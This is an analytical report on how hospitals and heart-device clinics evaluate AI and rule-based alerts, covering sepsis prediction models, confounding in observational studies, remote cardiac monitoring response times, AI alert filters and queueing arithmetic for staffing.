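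*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) examines this problem with data from the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system. Developers usually compare models by AUC, the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. The analysis shows that a model with a higher AUC can do less good when staff capacity is limited, even if the hospital sets the best threshold for each model. A hospital choosing between two products should therefore compare how many cases its own staff would find with each.

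### The Epic Sepsis Model and its replacement

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported an independent test on their own hospital's patients. At a standard threshold, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of its alerts were correct (its positive predictive value).

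The model also used antibiotic orders to calculate its score, so the score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the infection. Such an alert counts as correct in a validation study but is useless on the ward. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, argues that the model had learned doctors' suspicions rather than the patient's physiology. The commentary adds that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

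Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. The 2021 results are therefore still a fair warning, but only for hospitals using the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each health system, they found the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity.

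| Health system | Threshold (score out of 100) | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Median warning before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 94% | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | 20% | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. At the same sensitivity, the positive predictive value of version 1 was only 7% to 14%. Version 2 also gave a warning a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. But the thresholds in the table differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its cases.

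In these figures, each patient counts once, and counts as a success if the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began, even days earlier. But the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who gets an alert wants to know whether the patient will need treatment soon. When Wong and colleagues counted every high score separately, they found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Both methods can describe the same software, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor used.

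The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, because Version 2 gives no reliable score in that period without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The researchers also counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the figures omit any cases that doctors never treated.

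### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), used at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, put an icon in the patient list instead of interrupting clinicians. Clinicians who clicked on it saw the reasons for the alert and a question about whether the patient had sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, at clinicians' request, one hospital's version waited for a sign of organ damage before sending an alert. Waiting should reduce false alarms, but it also gives clinicians less warning.

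Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and issued alerts for 31,591 of them, or about 7%. It flagged 82% of the patients who later met the researchers' definition of sepsis. By that definition, about a quarter of its alerts were correct.

Clinicians answered 73% of all alerts within three hours and 89% eventually. These rates are unusually high for a passive notice, given that prescribers rarely responded to passive reminders. Emergency department staff and clinicians who had recently used TREWS were the most likely to answer, so training and practice probably helped.

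Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they answered. Only about half of these cases met the Johns Hopkins researchers' definition of sepsis, which uses the patient's later record. Some of the other patients may have had real infections that the definition missed, while some may have received antibiotics unnecessarily because clinicians trusted the alert. The researchers did not measure overprescribing and left that question to later work.

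The best-known TREWS result comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that they monitored 590,736 patients and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for symptoms and severity, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) in patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than in the rest. Johns Hopkins and some of the developers stand to earn money from TREWS through a licence to the company Bayesian Health.

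### Why quick answers may not explain the lower mortality

This result doesn't prove that answering alerts quickly saves lives. Nobody randomly assigned patients to quick or slow answers, although the commentary on Epic's model calls the study a trial. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and patients with an obvious infection may have been more likely both to get a quick answer and to survive.

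A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis, and how quickly clinicians respond makes no difference to any of them. Of these patients, 700 have clear symptoms, and 10% of them die. The other 300 have confusing symptoms, and 20% of them die. Clinicians confirm 80% of the clear cases within three hours, but only 50% of the confusing ones.

| | Clear cases | Confusing cases | Share who die |
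|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 560 | 150 | 12.1% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 140 | 150 | 15.2% |

Mortality is about three percentage points lower in the first group, even though quick confirmation prevented no deaths. This is confounding, because a third factor, the clarity of the symptoms, influences both the answer and the outcome.

The TREWS data suggest that something like this happened. Among patients with sepsis, clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts if the patient lacked key symptoms or was severely ill overall. They also dismissed more alerts in the evening and at night, when the hospital may have had fewer staff. The comparison group includes patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed or did not answer in time.

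Adams and colleagues adjusted for symptoms and severity, which should have removed part of the bias. But they could adjust only for what the hospital had recorded, which includes little about how ill a patient looks or how busy the nurse is. Confounding can also hide some of the benefit of quick responses, if clinicians rush to the patients who look closest to death. The dismissals make it more likely that the benefit is exaggerated, but we can't tell from the study how much of the 3.3 points is due to quick responses.

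A randomised trial could avoid the problem by showing alerts on some wards and hiding them on others. The hidden alerts, a form of shadow mode, would still let researchers identify the patients who triggered them. The trial would compare all patients who triggered an alert, whether or not a clinician answered it, so clinicians' choices would not affect which group a patient was in. It could also count unnecessary antibiotics in patients without sepsis, whom the TREWS mortality analysis left out.

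Such a trial would test the alert as a whole. To learn whether responding faster saves lives, researchers would have to randomise the response time. For instance, they could randomly assign half of the alerts to a nurse who must see the patient within 30 minutes and send the rest through the usual route.

### COMPOSER in San Diego

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared two emergency departments before and after they introduced a model called COMPOSER. It covered 5,065 patients with sepsis over 705 days before the change and 1,152 over 145 days afterwards. COMPOSER sent its alerts to nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor.

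The two departments received an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. At ten minutes each, that would be about 39 hours of work a month. The departments treated about 240 patients with sepsis a month, close to the number of alerts, although the alerts were not necessarily for the same people. In more than half of the responses, the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately. Nurses closed only 5.9% of the alerts without answering.

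In-hospital mortality among patients with sepsis was 10.3% before COMPOSER and 9.5% with it. A statistical model predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER, which puts the estimated benefit at 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives over five months. The observed fall accounts for only 0.8 points of that benefit. The other 1.1 points depend on the predicted rise, which nobody can check because there was no comparison group from the same months.

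The fall in mortality was significant at one hospital, which serves many poorer patients, but not at the other, which treats the most complex cases. Alerts may help more where staff would otherwise recognise sepsis late. Another change at the first hospital could also explain the result, although Boussina and colleagues report no other quality programme at the time.

Their analysis of nurses' answers has the same weakness as the TREWS study. For a typical 80-year-old man, they estimated 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Nurses presumably called a doctor sooner for patients who were more obviously infected, and those patients would probably have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

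### Trials from 2025 and 2026

The largest randomised test, the SCREEN trial, appeared in print in 2025. It used a simple rule called qSOFA instead of AI. An alert fired if a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* sets out the plan for 45 wards in Saudi Arabia:

1. For the first two months, the software recorded alerts on every ward but showed them to nobody.
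2. Every two months, five more wards, chosen at random, began to receive the alerts.
3. The bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team were notified, and the nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge each alert.

Electronic sepsis screening reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days in a trial of 60,055 patients at five hospitals, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). The adjusted relative risk was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

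This is stronger evidence than the TREWS or COMPOSER results because the trial randomized when each ward got the alerts. However, most patients without alerts came early in the trial, and most patients with alerts came later. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so Covid changed both the patients and their care during that time. The researchers adjusted for time, but the effects of the pandemic are hard to adjust for.

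If, as SCREEN suggests, a rule based on three signs can reduce deaths when staff must respond to its alerts, a hospital should compare a complex AI model with that rule, not just with having no alerts. A better model might find cases earlier or send fewer false alarms, but the trial suggests that much of the benefit comes from making someone look at the patient.

Trials of AI alerts have mostly been smaller. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises one in a Thai hospital that analysed 574 patients with sepsis. With the alert, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it. The median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The alert may have moved a modest number of patients from just over an hour to just under it, which would explain both results. A department that already gives antibiotics in 50 minutes has little to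 gain from an earlier warning.

A Korean study from 2026, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, evaluated a more general alert for patients who were getting worse. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, 6.7% of patients died in hospital with the alert and 9.8% without it (adjusted relative risk 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87). Doctors did not escalate antibiotics significantly sooner with the alert. Closer monitoring or faster intensive care might explain the lower mortality. Other changes at the hospitals might also explain it, because the alert was introduced in stages without randomising patients.

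Lausanne University Hospital used AI to monitor its quality of care instead of sending bedside alerts. Every six hours, the software sorted past data into confirmed, possible and invalidated sepsis, and staff saw the results on dashboards. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* reports that mortality among patients flagged with sepsis fell on wards with the programme but not on control wards. Recorded sepsis diagnoses also rose on the programme wards. If staff had begun testing for sepsis more often, the software might have flagged milder cases, which would lower mortality among flagged patients even if no more patients survived.

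*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which a language model gave doctors feedback on how well they had followed the US government's checklist for sepsis care. Compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Intensive care admissions and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly. The trial had only 301 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on deaths, but the result shows why better compliance can't be assumed to mean better survival.

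Few studies measure what happens to patients. In a 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts had looked at real-world outcomes. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of emergency department alerts of all kinds and found a lower risk of death with alerts (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). Taken with SCREEN, this makes it likely that a well-run alert saves some lives, though the case for any particular AI model is weaker.

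### Finding more cases with fewer alerts

Hospitals can ease the trade-off between sensitivity and workload by changing what happens after the score crosses the threshold.

One way is to add a second check before staff get an alert. Suppose the software uses the lower threshold from the first table, and the second check keeps 95% of correct alerts and removes 70% of false ones. Staff would receive about 106 alerts, 34 of them correct. They would find two more cases than with the higher threshold and handle 22 fewer alerts.

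*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a system like this, built by COMPOSER's developers. When the risk score falls in a range where it is unreliable, a language model assesses whether sepsis or one of 18 other conditions, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung, better explains the patient's illness. The second check helps most if it uses information that the first lacks, such as the doctor's notes. If both rely on the same misleading blood test, they may make the same mistake, as ADVOCATE's clinical and supervisory agents could.

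Another way to reduce the number of alerts is to silence repeats. Software that recalculates a score every 15 minutes could send 32 alerts about one patient in eight hours. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts for eight hours after the first, which greatly reduced the total. The remaining alerts were no more accurate, because the rule still lets the first false alarm through.

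The pause in alerts should begin when someone has examined the patient. If it began when the software sent the alert, an alert that nobody saw could block the next one for eight hours. A patient can also get worse after a nurse has correctly ruled out sepsis, so a sharp rise in the score or a worrying new blood result should end the pause early.

A hospital can also choose more carefully who receives the alerts. In San Diego, Boussina and colleagues chose nurses because nurses open patients' records often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and miss an alert that appears only in an open chart. A dedicated sepsis nurse has time set aside for the task and soon learns which alerts tend to be false. But the hospital has to cover nights and absences, and patients may have to wait for that nurse if several alerts arrive at once.

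The best evidence for involving another professional comes from a randomised study at a single US hospital that used Epic's original score. In the intervention group, a pharmacist was also notified and could help get antibiotics to the patient. Among 598 emergency patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the intervention group and 3.0 hours in usual care. Patients in the intervention group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in usual care. So even a score that had performed poorly elsewhere could help patients when the right person acted on it. The study can't separate the effect of the pharmacist from that of the score, because the intervention group had both.

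Software can also withhold a score when it has too little information. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which compares each patient with those in its training data. If the patient is too different, perhaps because someone mistyped a temperature or a key test is missing, the software labels the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a score. The developers reported that this reduced false alarms by 75%.

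Abstaining can make software look more sensitive than it is. Suppose the software labels 6 of the 40 patients with sepsis as indeterminate and finds 30 of the other 34. A developer could report 88% sensitivity, but the hospital would have found only 75% of its cases. This can happen in practice, as it did with the Michigan patients who had no blood count. An indeterminate result should lead to an action, such as repeating the missing test or asking a nurse to look at the patient, and the hospital should count these checks as part of the workload.

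A hospital can first test a threshold and these measures in shadow mode. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within about six percentage points takes around 200 patients with sepsis, or 5,000 patients in all if 4% have it. Reviewers must look for sepsis even in patients who triggered no alert. For patients who did trigger one, they must also note when doctors first suspected sepsis, so that the hospital knows how many alerts would have come before doctors suspected it.

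## Remote heart monitoring: how fast alerts are answered

With remote heart monitoring, patients' safety depends on how quickly staff answer alerts as well as on how accurate the alerts are. Unlike a sepsis alert, which reaches staff who are already in the hospital, an alert from an implanted heart device can arrive at 2 a.m. on a Saturday at a clinic that opens on Monday.

Most of the evidence concerns three kinds of implant. A pacemaker keeps the heart from beating too slowly, and a defibrillator corrects dangerously fast rhythms, if necessary with a shock. A loop recorder only records the heart's rhythm, usually to find the cause of fainting or a stroke. Other programmes monitor patients at home with scales, blood pressure cuffs and oxygen sensors.

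### The path of an alert

Suppose a 71-year-old man has a defibrillator, and the wire that connects it to his heart is starting to fail. The alert travels as follows:

1. The device measures an abnormal electrical resistance in the wire and stores an alert.
2. A transmitter by his bed, or an app on his phone, collects the alert. Many devices transmit only once a day.
3. The manufacturer's server receives the alert, posts it on a website for the clinic and may also send an email or text.
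4. A nurse opens the alert, checks the recording and, if necessary, consults an electrophysiologist, a doctor who specialises in heart rhythm.
5. The clinic phones the man and arranges treatment.

The alert can stall at any of these steps. *2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management* (Ferrick, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reports that up to half of patients fail to activate their transmitter. Others lose the connection later. Satish Raj, who co-chaired the consensus, told EP Lab Digest (*The 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS Expert Consensus Statement on Practical Management*, 2023) that a clinic can notice within days when a monitor that reports daily stops transmitting. If the patient has to start each transmission, a month without one may look normal. An alert can also sit unopened on one of several manufacturers' websites, or the man may not answer his phone.

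Remote monitoring is still much faster than waiting for the next appointment. Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Consensus Statement*, summarise two large randomised trials. In TRUST, the median time from detecting a rhythm problem to medical intervention was 1 day with remote monitoring and 35.5 days with clinic visits. In CONNECT, the median time from an event to a clinical decision was 4.6 days with remote monitoring and 22 days without it. Transmission usually takes a day or less, so most of the 4.6-day delay probably came from failed transmissions or from alerts waiting at the clinic.

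### What the 2023 consensus recommends

Heart rhythm societies from four regions of the world wrote the consensus. It divides important alerts into two groups:

- Red alerts warn of problems that could leave the patient without treatment from the device, such as a nearly empty battery or a failing wire. More than two shocks should also trigger one.
- Yellow alerts deserve a review but are less critical. *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care* gives the example of a gradual rise in the energy a pacemaker needs to trigger a heartbeat.

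Experts recommend that clinics review and act on high-priority alerts within one business day, starting with red alerts. This recommendation is based on opinion because no study has directly compared patients' outcomes at different response times. Ferrick and colleagues found no evidence that clinics need to respond immediately outside working hours, but they add that nobody has studied whether doing so would help.

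The EVOLVO trial, described in *Design of the evolution of management strategies of heart failure patients*, let clinics restrict alert notifications to business hours. Watanabe and colleagues report that patients with remote monitoring still had 35% fewer emergency visits than those with standard follow-up. This is somewhat reassuring, but the trial had only 200 patients, too few to show whether a rare fault on a Saturday night would do serious harm.

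If the man's wire starts to fail at 9 a.m. on a Friday and his device transmits that night, the clinic can act as late as 5 p.m. on Monday, 80 hours after the fault began, and still meet the standard of one business day. The Japanese guidance by Watanabe and colleagues allows two days and doesn't count days when the clinic is closed, which could extend the wait to Tuesday evening.

The consensus also recommends at least three full-time staff, clinical and administrative, for every 1,000 patients. Ferrick and colleagues started from measured working times, which implied 1.6 full-time staff in the United States for remote reviews and clinic visits together. The figure rose to 2.3 if loop recorders, which generate the most work, made up 30% of devices. They then allowed for leave, weekend work and tasks the measurements had left out. Allred, Seiler and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinic staff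 in 44 countries for *Current practices in managing patients with cardiac implantable electronic devices*, and 42% said their clinic had too few people.

Patients need to know the clinic's hours, whom to call about a faulty transmitter, and that an alert does not summon help. They should also have an emergency plan. The man should know to call an ambulance if he gets several shocks, even though his device will alert the clinic. Without that advice, he might wait at home for a phone call, believing somebody is watching his heart all night.

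### Measured response times and alert volumes

Some clinics have taken much longer than one business day to review transmissions. *Outsourcing the Remote Management of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes a hospital where the median review time was 11 days, and 21% of transmissions were still unreviewed after a month. After an outside monitoring centre took over, the median fell below 24 hours. The centre reviewed every transmission within two working days and passed 21.2% of them to hospital staff. The study compared two periods, not randomised groups, but such a large change is unlikely to have happened by chance.

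A clinic can also respond faster by receiving fewer useless alerts. *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* (Sane, Jäntti and colleagues, 2025) describes a Helsinki clinic that monitored 3,732 pacemakers and defibrillators in 2023. The devices sent 8,182 transmissions, including 2,306 alerts, and staff judged 57% of the alerts clinically irrelevant. They switched off each irrelevant alert for that patient, for example if it reported an irregular rhythm that doctors were already treating. The monthly alert rate fell by 44% over the year, and nurses looked at every alert on the business day it arrived.

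The researchers checked whether the clinic had switched off anything important. None of the 173 deaths among monitored patients was linked to a changed setting. The share of routine scheduled transmissions that needed action, 11% overall, did not change significantly. It might have risen if problems had been building up unseen. Sane and colleagues accept that one year is too short to prove the approach safe.

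The Helsinki clinic had about three and a half nurses and one electrophysiologist working half of each day, or roughly one full-time person per 1,000 devices. That is a third of the recommended number, but the figures exclude loop recorders and clinic visits.

Few clinics could produce figures like these. In the survey by Allred and colleagues, only 29% of respondents said their clinic tracked its performance. The most common measures were the numbers of patients, transmissions and visits, which don't show how quickly a clinic answers red alerts.

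### Sorting alerts with AI

AccuRhythm, one of the AI filters already in use for loop recorders, checks recordings that the device has labelled as a pause in the heartbeat or as atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm that can cause strokes. If AccuRhythm classifies the label as false, clinicians never see the alert, according to *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*.

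*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* reports that clinicians reviewed 41% fewer alerts for 445 patients after clinics switched on such a filter (2,509, down from 4,261). The filter hid only 1,007 alerts, 29% of those that would otherwise have reached staff. The rest of the drop occurred because the devices generated fewer alerts in the second period, so 29% is the better estimate of the filter's effect.

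A filter can hide a real problem. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* cites studies in which loop recorder filters kept 95.6% to 99.4% of true atrial arrhythmias, so they would hide 6 to 44 of every 1,000 real episodes. A patient with many episodes would probably still come to the clinic's attention, but one whose only episode was hidden might miss treatment that could prevent a stroke. The same paper describes a newer model for pacemakers and defibrillators that would have cut staff's review work by 92% in an outside test set without missing any true episodes. The model leaves a recording to staff unless its confidence in the answer is above 95%.

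Home readings are harder to sort because their meaning depends on the patient. An oxygen level of 89% may be normal for someone with chronic lung disease and an emergency for someone else. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) used 500 past readings to test Sentinel, an AI agent built by their company, AnsibleHealth. Sentinel used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to look up each patient's diagnoses, medicines, notes and earlier readings. It then put the reading in one of four classes, ranging from no issue to an emergency, which needs a call within an hour.

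Three clinicians judged each reading, and the researchers compared the agent with the majority:

| Majority judgement | Readings | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 24 | Recognised 23 as emergencies |
| Emergency or urgent (action within a day) | 104 | Put 92 in one of these two classes |
| Neither | 363 | Wrongly called 52 urgent or an emergency |

The most worrying result is the 12 urgent readings the agent missed, which it assigned to review within 14 days or to no action. Because there were only 24 emergencies, its true detection rate for them could plausibly be as low as 79%. The researchers also excluded 33 readings on which the clinicians' votes were tied, and these were probably among the hardest.

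Individual clinicians did worse than the agent, recognising 60% of emergencies when the researchers compared each of them with their colleagues. But the clinicians had only a prepared summary, while the agent could search the record. Some alerts counted as false alarms may have been correct. Two physicians re-examined the 17 cases where the agent's rating was furthest above the majority's, and after discussion they agreed with the agent in all of them.

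The agent took a median of 94.5 seconds per reading, so it could sort one at 3 a.m. almost immediately, but somebody would still have to phone the patient within the hour.

### Why TIM-HF2 helped and Tele-HF did not

Trials of home monitoring in heart failure suggest that collecting data is not enough. The table compares three of them.

| | Tele-HF | TIM-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,653, recently in hospital with heart failure | 710, in stable condition | 1,571, in hospital with heart failure within the past year |
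| Data | Patients phoned daily and keyed in their weight and symptoms | Heart tracing, blood pressure and weight | The same, plus oxygen level, heart rate and self-rated health |
| Who responded | The patient's cardiology practice, as part of routine care | A centre with doctors and nurses on duty day and night | A centre with doctors and nurses on duty day and night |
| Result | No benefit | No benefit | Risk of death 30% lower |

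Kim and colleagues report that monitoring in the Tele-HF trial did not significantly reduce deaths or returns to hospital. They add that the average patient generated 35 alerts requiring contact, and that the trial had no set rules for responding to them. According to *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure*, clinicians handled the data as they would any information from routine care. Patients also lost interest, and *Telemedicine in heart failure* reports that 14% never used the system and only about half used it more than three times a week.

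TIM-HF2 patients sent their readings automatically each day. *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation* reports that fixed rules ranked the readings by priority. The centre's staff reviewed them and stepped in when necessary. Over 12 months, the hazard ratio for death was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96), and patients lost fewer days to unplanned hospital stays. The benefit disappeared within a year after the programme ended.

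Kim and colleagues attribute this success to round-the-clock cover by clinicians who could change patients' drugs. That is plausible, but the first TIM-HF trial is evidence that it isn't the full explanation. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* describes the same kind of centre in both trials, with heart failure specialists and nurses available at all hours, yet the first trial had no effect on deaths. Most patients also used the system regularly, with 81% completing at least 70% of their daily transfers, according to *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients*.

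The choice of patients probably matters more than Kim and colleagues' explanation suggests. A later analysis of TIM-HF found signs of benefit in people who had recently been in hospital and did not have major depression. TIM-HF2 then recruited people with a recent hospital stay. Even a fast and powerful team has little to do for stable patients who already take the right drugs.

A fast answer matters more when an alert gives less warning. HeartLogic, which combines several signals from an implanted device, gave a median warning of 34 days before heart failure got worse, according to *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*. Waiting a weekend to change treatment uses little of that time, but waiting a month uses nearly all of it. For gradual problems like this, authority to raise a diuretic dose the next morning is probably more useful than a reply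 within minutes. A delay of minutes does matter when a patient is having repeated shocks or has a very low oxygen level.

No trial has separated the effect of answering alerts quickly from the effect of giving staff authority to change treatment. Researchers could do so by giving every patient the same sensors and randomising two things independently: whether staff cover nights and weekends, and whether nurses may change certain drugs within preset limits or must first reach the patient's doctor. AI agents that adjust doses of heart drugs would combine speed and authority, since they could make changes at any hour.

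### Reviewing a clinic's response times

A response-time review starts by recording when each step happened. Awan and Raza (2026), in *Remote Monitoring Is Only as Safe as Its Response Pathway*, call for separate times from the alert to its review, to contact with the family and to treatment. For the man with the failing wire, the record might look like this:

| Step | Time | Hours since the fault |
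|---|---|---|
| Wire starts to fail | Friday 9 a.m. | 0 |
| Server receives the alert | Saturday 2 a.m. | 17 |
| Nurse opens it | Monday 9 a.m. | 72 |
| Electrophysiologist judges it urgent | Monday 11 a.m. | 74 |
| Clinic reaches him by phone | Monday 3 p.m. | 78 |
| Doctor treats the fault | Tuesday 10 a.m. | 97 |

A clinic that counted only the working hours before it opened the alert would report a response time of zero, even though treatment came four days after the fault.

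The clinic should then report the median wait and the slowest tenth of waits, because an average can hide a few very long ones. A clinic open from 9 to 5 on weekdays is closed for 76% of the week. If alerts arrived evenly through the week, the median wait would be about 9 hours and the slowest tenth would be more than 47 hours, even if staff opened every waiting alert as soon as the clinic opened. Every alert would still meet the one-business-day standard. Reporting nights and weekends separately shows whether delays occur because the clinic is closed or because staff are overworked, which need different remedies.

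Response-time calculations must include unanswered alerts. If 12 of 100 alerts are still unopened at the end of the month, a clinic that leaves them out may report a fast response time based only on the other 88. Reviewers should also look for patients who sent no alerts because their transmitter was disconnected.

Faster responses don't prove that patients benefit, because staff may answer the clearest cases first. This may have happened with the TREWS alerts confirmed within three hours. So a review should also check a sample of the judgements and record what happened to the patients.

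Automatic escalation helps keep an alert from going unanswered because everyone assumes somebody else is handling it. During working hours, for instance, if nobody has recorded a judgement on a red alert after 30 minutes, the software could send it to a second nurse, and after an hour to the electrophysiologist on duty. The clock should keep running until someone records a judgement, because a nurse may open the alert and then get called away. If the clinic can't reach the patient, the software should prompt staff to try a relative. At night, escalation helps only if the clinic has someone on call.

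### Why a few more alerts can cause long delays

Suppose one nurse reviews alerts in the order they arrive, and each review takes 10 minutes on average. The nurse can clear six an hour, but a queue forms even at five an hour because alerts arrive in clusters and some reviews take much longer than others. If *a* alerts arrive each hour, the average time from arrival to completed review is 1/(6 − *a*) hours.

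| Alerts an hour | Share of the nurse's time in use | Average time to completion | Slowest tenth take more than | Alerts that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 1 hour 9 minutes | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 60 minutes | 2 hours 18 minutes | 37% |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 4 hours 36 minutes | 61% |

If alerts arrived at six an hour, the queue would keep growing, because the nurse can't use a quiet ten minutes at noon to review an alert that arrives at two. A busier nurse also has less spare time to catch up.

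The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the nurse takes no breaks and reviews alerts in the order they arrive, and that these conditions have lasted long enough for the average delay to stabilize. More uniform review times would shorten delays. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the average delay at 5.5 alerts an hour would be 65 minutes instead of two hours. Breaks and Monday morning backlogs make real delays longer.

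Now suppose the clinic promises to deal with urgent alerts within an hour. Over 100 hours, its patients have 50 urgent events. The software detects 45 of them (90% sensitivity) and sends 500 alerts in all, or 5 an hour. If the clinic lowers the alert threshold, the software detects 47 events (94%) and sends 550 alerts, or 5.5 an hour. If urgent alerts wait in the same queue as the rest, the nurse deals with about 28 of them within an hour at the old threshold but only 18 at the new one, even though the software detects two more urgent events.

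Escalation alone would not solve this. If the software escalated alerts left unanswered for an hour, then at 5.5 alerts an hour it would pass more than three an hour to the next person, most of them routine.

A second nurse would cut the average from two hours to about 13 minutes. A clinic should therefore not set its staffing by dividing total work by available hours, because that leaves no slack for busy periods. A filter that removed 29% of alerts, as the loop recorder AI did, would cut the average to 29 minutes, but the clinic would have to check what the filter removed.

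The clinic could also keep one nurse and have software move urgent alerts to the front of the queue. If the software moved one alert in ten, those alerts would take about 20 minutes on average, even with 5.5 alerts arriving an hour. The others would take a little over two hours on average, including any urgent alerts the software had mistakenly sorted as routine.
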